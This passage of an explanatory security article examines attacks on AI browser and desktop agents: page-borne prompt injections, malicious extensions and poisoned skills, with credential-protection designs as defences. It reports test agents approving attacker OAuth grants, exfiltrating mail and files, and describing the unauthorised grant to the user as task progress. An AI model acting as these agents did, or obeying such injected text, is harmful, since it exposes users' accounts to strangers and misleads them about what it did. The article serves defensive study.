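| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

The redirect shows how site separation can fail. A script on the puzzle page couldn't have read the private repository, but the agent could, because GitHub received a normal request from a signed-in browser.

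LayerX's evidence is limited. It gives no number of attempts and no model versions, and doesn't explain how Anthropic's patch failed. The credentials were in a plain text file that LayerX had created for the test. LayerX also claims that the method could make an agent change passwords or install malware, but in the test it describes, the agents only copied credentials. LayerX sells protection against such threats, so it benefits if customers take them seriously. Still, the method worked on all six products, which suggests that the weakness was not limited to one company's model.

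### Agents that approve access for a stranger

A more serious outcome is for the agent to give someone else access to the user's account. Criminals already trick people into doing this. They register an application with a service such as a mail provider, then lure a signed-in user to the service's genuine consent page. In an October 2026 study, Hossen tested whether text on a web page could get an agent to click "approve" there.

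Hossen built two scenarios on a private server, using the open-source Browser Use software with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page described an access review as an obstacle to the work and suggested choosing the positive option. A link led to a consent page on another origin, where an outside application requested access to the account.

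In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note in the guide listed an outside address to register as a webhook, a web address to which a service automatically sends data whenever something happens in an account. That address would then receive the account's billing events.

With no added defence, the agent took the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). In 92 runs with a harmless note, it never attempted either. In the consent scenario, the harmless page also lacked the link to the consent page, which could also explain the difference. The harmless webhook guide kept its link to the settings page, and the agent still made no attempts in 20 runs, which is better evidence that the note made the difference.

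The webhook was less clearly unauthorised, because the user had asked the agent to do the setup tasks. Hossen argues that the user delegated the work but didn't choose where her billing data should go. That seems right for a decision with such lasting effects, though some users might expect the agent to follow the guide. In the consent scenario, the access was clearly unauthorised, because a user who asks for a summary isn't asking the agent to give a stranger access.

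Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly that only the user's task could authorise a grant and that it should not trust page text, but it still approved access in 7 of 10 runs. On an earlier version of the pages, which used standard terms such as "OAuth consent" and labelled the hostile note as untrusted in the code, the same instruction cut approvals to 1 in 10 runs. A developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have thought the instruction worked well.

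Checking the request at the service was much more effective. Before each run, Hossen gave the server a list of what the user's task authorised, and the server rejected anything else. The agents still tried to carry out the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs, and the server blocked every attempt. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. But the server received a correct list each time, and a real service would need a reliable way to get one.

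When the user's task named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the page's request in 5 of 5 runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and didn't try in any of 8. But GPT-5.5 approved access in all 8 undefended runs where the user asked only for a summary, so it seems to have needed a named account to compare against.

The note's wording also mattered. On the earlier pages, a less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model. The perfect score was measured only with clear, visible notes and two models, neither of them among the newest. Hossen's server also didn't require users to re-enter a password before approving access, as some real services do for sensitive permissions, and it didn't require an administrator's consent.

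### From a session to a lasting grant

When an injected instruction makes an agent forward a payroll file, the attacker gets only that file. To get another, the attacker has to fool the agent again while it is still signed in. But if the agent approves an access request from the attacker's application, the service gives that application its own token. The attacker can then use the token from another computer, without fooling the agent again or relying on it to stay signed in.

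Suppose the bookkeeper's agent approves an attacker's application that can read the firm's mail. She logs out that evening, clears the browser's cookies and removes the extension. The agent has lost its access, but the attacker's application may still have a valid token and could keep reading new mail for months. Device-bound sessions wouldn't help, because the attacker never took a cookie. If the agent ran in a cloud browser, deleting the machine wouldn't help either, because the mail provider stores the grant. A webhook lasts in much the same way, except that the service sends the attacker each new billing event automatically.

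To end the access, she has to find the application or webhook in the account's settings and remove it, and she may have no reason to look. In Hossen's runs without defenses, the agents reported the approval to the user as progress on the task. GPT-5.5, for example, said that it had cleared the access review and that the export could go ahead.

The agent's final answer can lead to harm even if the service blocks the request. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the server stopped, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would grant the access herself, and the service would have no reason to block it.

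## What does running on the user's own computer add to the risk?

Running an agent on the bookkeeper's laptop adds risk because the laptop holds a great deal that a cloud browser never receives, and because other software on it can interfere with the agent. But an agent that approves an attacker's access to the firm's mail does the same damage whether its browser runs on her laptop or on a provider's server.

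### What is on the laptop

The user's browser profile contains saved passwords, her browsing history and a cookie for every site she is signed in to. Her disk also holds client files, tax returns and perhaps SSH keys or credentials for a cloud service. If she has a Mac and an iPhone, her text messages, including one-time codes, may be there too. Her password manager may be unlocked. The agent's own app also stores tokens for connected services and often a record of past conversations.

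An attacker can use some of these items to get others. A text message may contain the code needed to log in with a stolen password, and a password manager may give access to accounts she hasn't used for years.

Desktop operating systems stop users from reading each other's files, but they have traditionally let any program read most of the files of the person who runs it. An agent on a laptop, like any other program, therefore often starts with access to far more than its task requires. Phones, by contrast, give each app its own storage.

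### What each permission grants

Chrome and macOS limit some of this access by making software ask for permission, but the names of the permissions don't always make clear how much they allow.

| Permission | What it grants |
|---|---|
| Chrome: access to a site's pages | Reading the text of those pages, filling in fields and changing what is on the page |
| Chrome: cookies | Reading the cookies of sites the extension may access |
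| Chrome: debugger | Controlling the browser, including clicks, scrolling and typing |
| macOS: screen recording | Capturing what any app has on the screen |
| macOS: accessibility | Reading the buttons and text in other apps' windows, clicking and typing |
| macOS: full disk access | Reading files that macOS otherwise keeps from apps, such as stored mail and messages |

The debugger permission matters most for a browser agent. Yashar and Shelev (2026) explain in *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* that it gives an extension full control of the browser through the interface developers use to inspect and test pages. Perplexity's Comet browser relies on this permission. Perplexity installs Comet's agent extensions with the browser, so the user never sees a request for the permission and can't remove the extensions through the usual settings page.

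Developer tools can also expose secrets that aren't visible on the page. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis of the beta version, found that Claude could list the network requests a tab had made. The list left out headers and message bodies but included web addresses, which sometimes contain access tokens or session identifiers.

An assistant's description of its own abilities is a poor guide to its permissions. When Yashar and Shelev asked Copilot in Edge to open a website, it replied that it couldn't. But the browser contained a tool for opening pages, and they ran it by sending a command from Copilot's own web page.

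An agent that controls a Mac's screen needs the screen recording and accessibility permissions, neither of which is limited to particular apps. When ChatGPT's Computer plugin asks the user to approve one app at a time, OpenAI's software has to enforce those choices, because macOS has already given it access to the whole screen. On Windows, an ordinary desktop program can usually read the user's files, capture the screen and send clicks to other programs without requesting comparable permissions.

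### Extensions that give orders to the agent

Many people have a dozen browser extensions, from ad blockers to coupon finders. A malicious one can already read pages on the sites it has access to. If it can send instructions to the agent's extension, it can also use everything the agent can reach.

An AI agent's browser extension has to receive messages from its maker's website, so the developer lists the sites it will accept messages from. Chrome checks the origin of the page that sent each message and rejects messages from any other site. But another extension may be able to run its own script inside a page on the maker's website, and messages from that script then arrive with the right origin.

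LayerX found this weakness in Claude in Chrome and named it ClaudeBleed. The extension trusted any script running on claude.ai, no matter who had put it there. LayerX built an extension that declared no special permissions and used it to give Claude orders. Following those orders, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider, copied source code from a private GitHub repository and sent an email on the attacker's behalf. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

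LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about it from an earlier report and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. The 6 May update left that part in place and added approval steps instead. LayerX reports that it could bypass Claude's approval steps before and after the update. Its main complaint was that Anthropic had added questions for the user without checking who was sending the instructions.

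The security firm Manifold reported two related flaws in May. According to Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail*, Anthropic had fixed neither in the eight versions it had released by early July. Anthropic had closed one report because an internal report already covered the issue, and the other because it believed nothing outside its own systems could reach the flaw. Independent researchers disputed the second reason.

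Techlicious says the two flaws together could expose a user's Gmail without the user approving anything, but The Hacker News (2026) says that with the first flaw, the user still has to approve the task in the default mode before Claude reads any mail. Manifold rated the danger of that flaw at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 for users who let Claude act without asking.

Some similar problems were fixed faster and more completely. ShadowPrompt, which the security firm Koi found, let any website send prompts to Claude's extension as if the user had typed them. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, attributes it to two ordinary mistakes. The extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and one of those subdomains hosted another company's CAPTCHA component with a scripting flaw. Koi says that Anthropic confirmed the report within 24 hours and patched the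 extension within three weeks, and that the CAPTCHA's maker fixed its part in February 2026. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Google released a fix in early January for a flaw that let an extension take over Chrome's Gemini panel.

### From a browser tab to the operating system

A malicious extension normally stays within the browser. An agent app on the same computer can give it a way out.

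Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop app, which could run commands on their computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension able to control claude.ai could also send commands through Dispatch. In the demonstration, Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package but went ahead after the researchers sent a reassuring message written as if by the user. The package only opened the Calculator app, a common, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run other code.

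The browser and the desktop app didn't have to be on the same machine. Suppose the bookkeeper signs in to her personal Claude account on her work laptop and on her home computer. A bad extension at home could then run commands on her work laptop, where her employer may have banned such extensions.

Anthropic received the report in May, accepted it, and said it aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman argues that this won't solve the underlying problem, because other features, such as Claude Code's Remote Control and Cowork sessions, also let a web session direct an agent on the user's computer by design. A signed-in web session shows that someone has access to the account, he argues, but not that the user wanted a command to run on her machine. This is the same problem as with bearer tokens, except that it puts the user's computer at risk as well as her account. Weizman's company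 sells protection for such computers, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

An agent on the user's own computer can also expose local services to attack. Many programs, especially developers' tools, run a small server at an address called localhost, which accepts connections only from the same computer. Their makers often leave out a password because other computers can't connect. An agent in the user's browser can connect, so a hostile page that steers the agent may be able to reach these services through it. A cloud browser normally can't reach them, because its "localhost" is the remote machine it runs on.

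The agent's own app may open such a service. *Open Sesame!*, by aicentral, says that a November 2025 disclosure revealed a local interface in Comet that gave access to the computer itself without the user's explicit permission. Perplexity disabled the interface after publication without announcing the change.

### Malware that copies cookies and tokens

Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords, cookies and other valuable files from a computer and send them to criminals. They usually arrive with an unofficial download. They work whether or not the computer has an agent on it, but an agent gives them more to steal.

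In 2024, Google began making Chrome's cookies harder to steal on Windows by tying their encryption to Chrome itself, so that other programs could no longer simply decrypt them. Some malware then began using remote debugging, a developer feature that lets another program start Chrome with a control channel open and request its cookies. Since version 136, released in spring 2025, Chrome has ignored the command that opens this channel for the default profile, where most people keep their everyday sessions. Developers can still use the channel with a separate data folder, which has its own encryption key and none of those sessions.

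The change also affected developers whose agents used that command to drive the user's everyday browser. They had to find another way, such as an extension. Chrome's restriction doesn't cover an extension with the debugger permission, because the extension already works inside the profile.

In August 2026, Anthropic told some customers that a criminal was using stolen Claude sessions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reproduces the notice from a user's post. The thief had taken Claude logins from data collected by common infostealer malware, then used up the customers' paid allowance. Anthropic signed out the affected sessions, which made the stolen copies useless, and removed saved payment cards. It found infections on Windows computers and a small number of Macs, but no sign that phones or tablets were involved. According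 to SC Media's *Infostealer malware compromises Claude accounts, bypassing 2FA*, the thief did not need a second factor or the company's single sign-on.

The user who posted the notice had downloaded a pirated game. Anthropic had no reason to think the malware was connected with Claude, and nothing in the notice suggests that an agent had been hijacked. The notice describes stolen usage, which costs money but doesn't expose a mailbox. A stolen session could be worth more to a thief if the account had mail or files connected, because the thief might ask the agent to search them.

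An agent that runs entirely on the user's computer may leave even more in its files. OpenClaw is a personal agent of this kind. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, found a real infection in which malware had taken a victim's OpenClaw folder. It contained three kinds of material:

- The configuration file held the victim's email address and a gateway token, which lets a program connect to the agent. An attacker could use it from elsewhere if the victim had left the agent's port open to the internet.
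- A device file held a private key. With it, an attacker could sign messages as the victim's computer and might get access to paired services.
- Text files held the agent's instructions and its memory, which Hudson Rock says probably included private messages and calendar events.

This case involved one victim, and Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone used the stolen files. The malware took the agent's folder during a broad search for files with promising names and types, not through a feature built for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock predicted that malware authors would soon write dedicated modules for agents.

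Some infostealers, malware that steals saved logins and other data, now look for the files of AI coding agents. Gen Digital, which makes consumer antivirus software, describes two that do this, including Remus, which targets Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. Over three months the company detected the two among tens of thousands of its Windows users, though it notes that the counts may overlap and that a detection isn't a successful infection. In October 2026, Symantec reported that new versions of a third infostealer, Aoki, take login files and cookies for Claude, ChatGPT and several coding assistants (Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026)). Earlier versions had concentrated on browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) covers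 a similar finding by Check Point about malware it calls Aokigahara, which may be the same program.

Criminals can also get the agent to do the searching. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user installs to teach an agent a new task. Zenity (2026), a security company, found attackers who had copied legitimate skills, waited for the copies to gain a good record, and then added instructions to look for SSH keys and cloud credentials on developers' computers. The affected family of skills had well over a million installs in total before Vercel and GitHub removed the listings, but that number doesn't show how many people lost credentials.

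### Zenity's attacks on five products

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented PleaseFix, a set of attacks on five browser agents. The attacks used hostile text in ordinary material such as an email, a calendar invitation or a comment on a social media post. To trigger an attack, the user only had to ask the agent for something routine.

| Product | What the researchers reached | The maker's response |
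|---|---|---|
| Comet | Local files, a 1Password vault and full control of the computer | Blocked access to local files; Zenity got around the block twice |
| Claude in Chrome | Gmail, the whole of Google Drive, and Slack, X and Claude accounts | Classed the reports as "informative"; unpatched in August |
| ChatGPT Atlas | WhatsApp messages to contacts, an Amazon order and a private GitHub repository | Acknowledged the January report; unpatched in August |
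| Edge with Copilot | Browsing history and a database on the user's computer | Did not patch everything Zenity reported |
| Chrome with Gemini | Servers in an Amazon cloud account and a command line on the user's computer | Patched everything Zenity reported |

The results come mainly from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, and the responses from SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* and SC Media's report on the conference talk. Zenity gives no success rates, so the table shows only what worked at least once. The company sells protection for agents and announced $125 million in new funding that week.

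Only some of these attacks depended on the user's own computer. An agent in a cloud browser signed in to the same Gmail and Slack accounts could have done much of what Claude did. Zenity took over the Slack and X accounts by having Claude read the verification codes sent to the victim's email, which an agent in a cloud browser with access to that mailbox could also read. The WhatsApp messages and the Amazon order needed only logged-in sessions.

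The attacks on Comet used what was already on the victim's laptop. A calendar invitation led Comet to read local files and send them out. Comet also used the victim's unlocked 1Password extension to take the vault, change the master password and lock the owner out. Comet, Gemini and Edge all reached services running on the computer. Comet gained control of the computer through tools for running AI models, and Gemini did so through a Jupyter notebook, a program for writing and running code. Edge damaged a database through its administration page.

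According to SC Media, Chrome with Gemini was the only product that did well. The researchers had trouble getting it to open a hostile address and couldn't get it to tamper with local files. Google patched all the reported flaws and paid the researchers $1,000, while the other makers said some flaws were known, couldn't be reproduced or weren't worth fixing.

That praise seems to conflict with Zenity's own summary, in which Gemini opened a command line on the victim's machine. Anyone with a command line can read and change files. SC Media may have meant only that Gemini couldn't open files without using another program. Gemini's advantage therefore seems real but smaller than the news report suggests.

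Zenity's results don't isolate the cause of that advantage. One likely factor is that Gemini had fewer dangerous abilities to begin with. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) faults Comet for opening up the user's files, Claude for running scripts on any website, and Gemini for having access to localhost. The second model that Google added in December 2025 to check the agent's planned actions may also have helped.

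### What a patch can remove

Borah, who works for the security vendor Akto, distinguishes bugs in an agent's software, which its maker can fix, from the agent's authority, which is what it is allowed to do when everything works. Companies tend to treat the two as one problem, but Borah argues that patches don't change the agent's authority.

The ShadowPrompt fix stopped websites from sending prompts directly to Claude's extension. But Claude could still open every account in the user's browser, so an attacker who found another way to steer it could use the same accounts. Bargury made a similar point about the attacks at Black Hat: "This is not a bug." The attacks rely on what people install these agents to do, which is read pages and act in accounts.

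Patches can reduce an agent's authority, so Borah goes too far in saying that they never do. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files in code instead of leaving the agent to decide whether to open them. Zenity Labs confirmed in February 2026 that the original attack no longer worked. Retiring Dispatch also removes an ability along with the flaw. In both cases the maker could remove the feature because most users would hardly miss it. Anthropic can't do the same with Claude in Chrome's access to web pages.

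Removing an ability in code is also hard to do completely. Zenity got around Perplexity's block twice by writing a file's address in slightly different forms, because each fix blocked only the route the researchers had reported and left other routes to the same files open.

### A sandbox around part of the program

The edition of Claude's desktop app for government agencies, like Cowork's local sessions, uses its virtual machine only to run commands and code. The agent loop, the file tools and connections to other services run outside it, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*. Screen control, where available, must also run outside the virtual machine because it operates the user's other programs.

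Suppose the bookkeeper keeps invoices on a shared network drive. A script that Claude runs in the virtual machine can't reach that drive, but Claude's file tools can read, search and change the files on it. An administrator who knew only that Claude runs in a virtual machine might wrongly conclude that Claude couldn't reach the drive.

The parts outside have their own limits. The file tools prompt the user before reading or writing outside the attached folders, and web fetches go only to hosts the administrator has approved. That list doesn't apply to connectors, which contact services such as Microsoft 365 directly from the user's computer, so an administrator has to limit them through separate rules for each tool.

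The desktop app enforces these limits, so if an attacker took over the app, the virtual machine would not protect the rest of the laptop.

### Muse and the text messages

A cloud agent can also gain access to the user's laptop through a companion app. Muse runs on a virtual machine at Meta but has a Mac app. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that after he installed the app, Muse could read all his text messages, although he thought he had explicitly refused. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Aten discovered the app had synced the messages from his computer. David Singleton, a Meta executive, answered that syncing is opt-in, which implied that Aten must have turned it on.

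Aten is certain he never agreed to this access. macOS normally blocks apps without full disk access from reading stored messages, so someone probably granted a broad permission on that Mac. That wouldn't show that he understood what the permission would mean for his messages. Aten argued that a system shouldn't surprise people with this kind of access, even if he had clicked something by mistake.

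No attacker was involved, and he had chosen to install the agent that received his texts. But the agent runs elsewhere, so the texts had left his computer, and keeping the laptop secure would no longer be enough to protect them.

### The case for the user's computer

When agents run locally, a single break-in at a provider can't expose many customers' sessions. An attacker has to infect each user's machine separately, though Gen Digital's figures suggest that infostealers do this on a large scale.

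The government edition of Claude's desktop app keeps more data on the user's computer than most products do. It stores conversations, a detailed log of the agent's actions and connector tokens only there, and encrypts the tokens with the operating system's own tools. The app must still send whatever the agent reads to the model's servers, but Anthropic says its service passes requests to the model without recording their content, so the provider keeps no lasting copy.

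The encryption protects a lost or stolen laptop better than an infected one. On Windows, the tool Anthropic uses normally decrypts data for any program running as the same user, which may include malware.

A local agent also works where the user can see it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI gave Atlas a "Watch Mode" to keep users aware of the agent's actions on sensitive sites, and a logged-out mode for tasks that needed no account. A user who sees an agent open her bank's website during a search for packaging can stop it. But people look away, and some attacks show few visible signs. In one version of the file theft from Comet, the agent worked entirely in the background with no warning, and Zenity says the user's original task appeared to finish normally.

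Much of the added danger comes from what else is on the computer, which the user can partly control. The bookkeeper could run the agent in a separate Chrome profile that has no other extensions and is signed in only to the supplier portals. That would keep her mail, her bank and her coupon finder away from the agent's browser. To protect her files and local services as well, she would need to run the whole agent on a separate computer or in a virtual machine.

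## Can an agent sign in without seeing the password, and does that help?

An agent on a separate computer or in a clean browser profile starts without any logins, so someone has to sign it in. OpenAI tells users never to type their passwords into the chat. If the bookkeeper typed her webmail password there, it would stay in the conversation history. It would also be in the prompt alongside everything the agent reads later, so a hostile page could tell the agent to send it somewhere.

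There are three common ways to sign an agent in without showing it the credential. A password manager can fill in the login page while the agent has stopped reading it. The user can type the password into a form that sends it straight to a cloud browser. For a connector, a separate service can add the token after the request has left the agent's workspace. All three make it much harder to steal the credential through the agent, but a signed-in agent can still misuse the account.

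### 1Password fills the page

The password manager 1Password added support for Claude in July 2026. The integration works on Macs with Claude in Chrome and needs both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions.

Before Claude can request a login, its desktop app must pair with the 1Password app. On macOS, 1Password checks the app's cryptographic signature to confirm that the request comes from genuine Anthropic software on its list of trusted partners. The user confirms the pairing once, and 1Password saves it.

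Pairing alone doesn't release any passwords. Each time a new agent session starts, Claude's app gives 1Password an identifier for it, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session. The sender of every later request must prove that it holds those keys. This check is necessary because browser extensions can send each other messages, and 1Password assumes that any of them might try to connect. A malicious coupon extension could ask for the bookkeeper's bank password, but 1Password would reject the request because the extension has no session keys.

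When the agent reaches a login page, it tells 1Password what it is trying to do and can add a short reason. A hijacked agent could write anything in this description, so 1Password uses it only to search for matching logins and to show the user, as plain text, what the agent wrote. The user can approve the suggested login, pick another or refuse. Approval requires Touch ID or another biometric check, according to Help Net Security's *Claude can now sign into websites with 1Password without exposing your credentials* (2026).

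1Password's desktop app then sends the approved login to its browser extension over an encrypted channel. Claude receives only the login's title, username and saved websites. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the password. The extension then submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields, including the password, before Claude resumes.

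The extension fills in a login only on a page whose address matches the website saved with that login. This protects against phishing, since a copy of the supplier's page at another address would not receive the login, even if it fooled both the agent and the user.

1Password also has an Agentic Mode, which hides 1Password's buttons and suggestions in any tab that an agent controls. When Zenity's researchers took over a 1Password vault through Comet, the agent used the victim's unlocked extension. Agentic Mode should make that attack harder wherever 1Password can detect that an agent is in control.

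The extension keeps the approved login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. It erases this copy when the agent signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most. Erasing the password does not end access to the account, although MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) says that access ends with the task. Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, so the supplier's cookie stays in her profile afterwards. Unless she logs out or the site ends the session, Claude could use the account in a later task without asking 1Password.

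1Password lists four risks that it accepts:

- Malware running under the user's account on the Mac can interfere with the protections.
- After pairing, 1Password relies on Claude's app to identify its sessions honestly. A compromised app could request logins, though the user would still have to approve each one.
- Once the extension submits a password, the website has it, and so does any script running on the page.
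- After sign-in, only the agent's own safeguards govern what it does in the account.

Keeping the password out of the model's view also depends partly on Anthropic's software. Claude's extension has permission to read the page throughout, and its own code seems to pause the reading, rather than a technical barrier that 1Password controls. A hijacked model can't get around the pause, but a compromised extension might.

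The password manager is itself a target. In November 2026, 1Password reported a breach that began with an employee's GitHub account. The intruder got some customers' names and email addresses, but no vault contents, according to MacRumors.

Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* notes that the first version couldn't use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, or buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

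### A form that sends the password to a cloud browser

A cloud browser can't use an extension on the user's Mac so easily, so OpenAI and Anthropic both built forms for entering passwords.

When ChatGPT Work reaches a login page, it pauses. A second model checks for signs of phishing in the request and in the place where the user's details would go. The user then sees the site's address and a preview of the login form, and can inspect the live page before typing her username and password. If the site requires a one-time code, she enters that too. These details go directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model working on the task never sees the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them.

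The remote browser does keep the session. In MacStories' test, the reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use both through ChatGPT on a Mac. This is convenient, but it makes the sessions available on any device where the owner uses that ChatGPT account. Someone who took over the account might be able to have the agent use those sessions without knowing the sites' passwords.

Claude Duet has a similar form inside the Claude app. The form encrypts the password and sends it to Duet's cloud browser, which enters it on the website. *Claude Duet 的四道憑證防線，能搬回自家專案* (17802032796, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developers' forum, summarises Anthropic's safety page as saying the form uses a one-time key that exists only on the browser's machine. If so, other servers that relay the password shouldn't be able to read it.

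Duet's browser runs in its own virtual machine, and the agent controls it through a small set of commands, such as opening a page, clicking and typing. The agent receives page text and downloaded files, but not cookies. A hijacked agent therefore can't copy the session cookie into a message to the attacker, whereas an agent that can read browser files could.

The remote browser must briefly hold the password in readable form to enter it. An attacker who controlled that machine, or an employee with enough access, could take it then. This risk doesn't arise with 1Password for Claude, because the password never passes through Anthropic's systems. The website and its scripts receive the password in either case.

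A criminal could also imitate the password form instead of attacking the machine. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic warns Duet's users that genuine password requests appear only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, and only during a sign-in that the user started, so a request that arrives by email or text message is fraudulent. People who are used to typing their bank password into a chat app may find a fake request there more believable.

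Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a list of accepted risks as specific as 1Password's. OpenAI says its safeguards against phishing, prompt injection and unintended actions don't remove every risk. Anthropic says it is still testing Duet's cloud browser and sign-in form. It also plans to let Duet use 1Password, which has since launched a similar tool for other companies' agents, including Muse and Dots.

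### A token added outside the agent's workspace

With a connector, the credential to protect is the OAuth token, not the password.

Suppose the bookkeeper connects her firm's mail to an agent built on Anthropic's Managed Agents service. Anthropic keeps the mail tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. To search for new invoices, the agent sends a request to a proxy, along with a token that identifies only the agent's session. The proxy finds the matching mail token in the vault and uses it to call the mail service. The agent gets back the messages. Anthropic says even the software running the agent loop never handles the credentials. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) says Duet follows the same design.

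The vault also has to send each token only to the right place. OpenAI, which offers developers a similar vault, ties each credential to the address of one server, so a hijacked agent can't get the vault to attach the firm's GitHub token to a request for the attacker's site. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the address that receives a refresh token can't be changed after a developer creates the credential.

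A token can still leak in the reply, because some services return error messages that repeat the request, including the token that the proxy added. Docker's sandboxes for agents use the same method. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy searches each reply for secrets that developers define themselves and masks them, including versions in several common encodings. Docker says this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service might split the secret across two fields or send it over a kind of connection that the proxy doesn't inspect.

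Settings can also weaken the protection. Docker's "passthrough" option puts the real OAuth token inside the sandbox. On Linux computers without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in an ordinary file, where any program with access to the file can read them.

Apart from such leaks, an attacker must break into the vault, the proxy or the service that issued the token to get it. A provider's vault may hold tokens for many customers, so a break-in there could do far more damage than one infected laptop.

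Docker's handling of SSH keys shows the limits of all these methods. The private key stays on the developer's computer, and a program in the sandbox can't read or copy it. But the program can ask for a signature made with the key, which is all it needs to log in to a server. A hijacked agent could do the same for as long as it had the connection.

### One mailbox, four kinds of access

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is sorting the firm's mail when it opens a message with a hidden instruction to find the payroll files and send them to an outside address, and the agent follows the instruction. The damage it can do depends on the access it has.

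| What the agent has | What it could do in the mailbox | What the attacker might keep | How to end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password | Anything the bookkeeper can do | The password itself, and copies of mail | Change the password and sign out all sessions |
| A session only | Nearly the same, including sending and deleting mail | Copies of mail, and any forwarding rule the agent set up | Sign out the session, then remove unfamiliar rules and apps |
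| A read-only token | Read all mail | Copies of mail, if the agent can send them out another way | Remove the connected app in the mail account |
| A token for the "Invoices" label | Read the messages with that label | Copies of those messages | Remove the connected app in the mail account |

Hiding the password from the agent helps most after an attack. An attacker who learns the password can sign in again next month, and can try it on the firm's other accounts in case the bookkeeper reused it. A second factor may stop him, but not every site asks for one. Some mail services also ask for the password again before changing it or the recovery address, so an agent with only a session couldn't make either change.

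Hiding the password from the agent makes almost no difference during the attack. The agent can forward the payroll files just as easily from a session that 1Password opened as from one it opened itself with a password in its prompt. In both cases, the mail service receives a valid cookie with the request, so it sends the message. The agent could also create a forwarding rule or approve an outside application, as Hossen's test agents did, which could give the attacker access even after the session ends.

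The read-only token is the first of the four to change what the mail service will allow. The service would reject a request to send, delete or forward a message, even if an attacker had completely fooled the agent. But as with Muse's read-only access to Gmail, the agent could still read all the mail and might send its contents out through a web page.

If the token were limited to invoices, the agent couldn't open the payroll files. A malicious invoice could still make the agent report the wrong amount, but it couldn't make the agent fetch anything outside the token's limits, because the mail service would refuse the request.

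A service has to offer such a token, and its permissions usually cover kinds of action rather than particular jobs. Anthropic's vault documentation uses a Slack credential with permissions to see channels and post messages. That is narrower than a full Slack session, but a hijacked agent could still post something harmful. Similarly, a mail service may offer read-only access but apply it to the whole mailbox.

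The firm could get much the same result by sending supplier invoices to a separate mailbox and connecting the agent only to that. Alternatively, the connector software could hold a token for all the mail and pass on only messages with the right label. This is more convenient, but the connector software would then enforce the limit instead of the mail service, and an attacker who broke into that software would have the token for all the mail.

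A bank can give an agent narrower access than a full login. In November 2026, Anthropic added a feature that connects Claude to users' bank and card accounts. Claude can read the transactions but cannot move money, MacRumors reports. If a user instead signed a browser agent in to her bank's website, its session might allow transfers, and she would be relying on the agent's safeguards and the bank's checks to prevent unwanted ones.

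### Sessions tied to one device

Device-bound session credentials, the Chrome feature that Ackerman and colleagues describe, make a session cookie hard to use on any other computer.

Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* explains that device-bound sessions rely on a private key kept in the computer's security chip, which on Windows is the Trusted Platform Module. When a site's short-lived cookie expires, Chrome contacts the site's renewal address and proves that it still has the key, according to VPNCentral's *Google starts rolling out device-bound Chrome sessions*.

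Availability is still limited. Google announced public availability for Chrome on Windows in April 2026, starting with version 146, although Rubery gives version 145 for the developer release. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) reported that macOS would follow in a later version. Google turned the protection on by default for Workspace users on Windows in May, but other sites have to add support themselves. The bookkeeper's Google mail might therefore have the protection while her supplier portals don't.

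The protection doesn't limit an agent running in her own Chrome, and malware that controls the browser on her laptop could also use the session there.

The effect is much greater when a user wants to move her sessions to a cloud browser. Some services upload a whole Chrome profile so that the agent starts with all her logins. A device-bound cookie would work there for a short time at most, because the key can't leave her laptop's chip. The site ends the copied session because it has no way to distinguish a copy she made for her agent from a stolen one.

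A secure sign-in form avoids this problem, because the user starts a new session in the cloud browser without copying anything. If that browser supported device-bound sessions too, the site could tie the new session to the provider's machine, and cookies stolen from the provider would be hard to use elsewhere. As more sites adopt the feature, products that copy cookies will probably have to ask users to sign in again instead.

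Cowork's cookie import already has gaps of this kind. On Macs and Linux, Anthropic lets users import from Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium and Firefox, but on Windows only from Firefox. This is more likely due to the way Chrome encrypts its stored cookies on Windows than to device-bound sessions, which would affect only the sites that use them.

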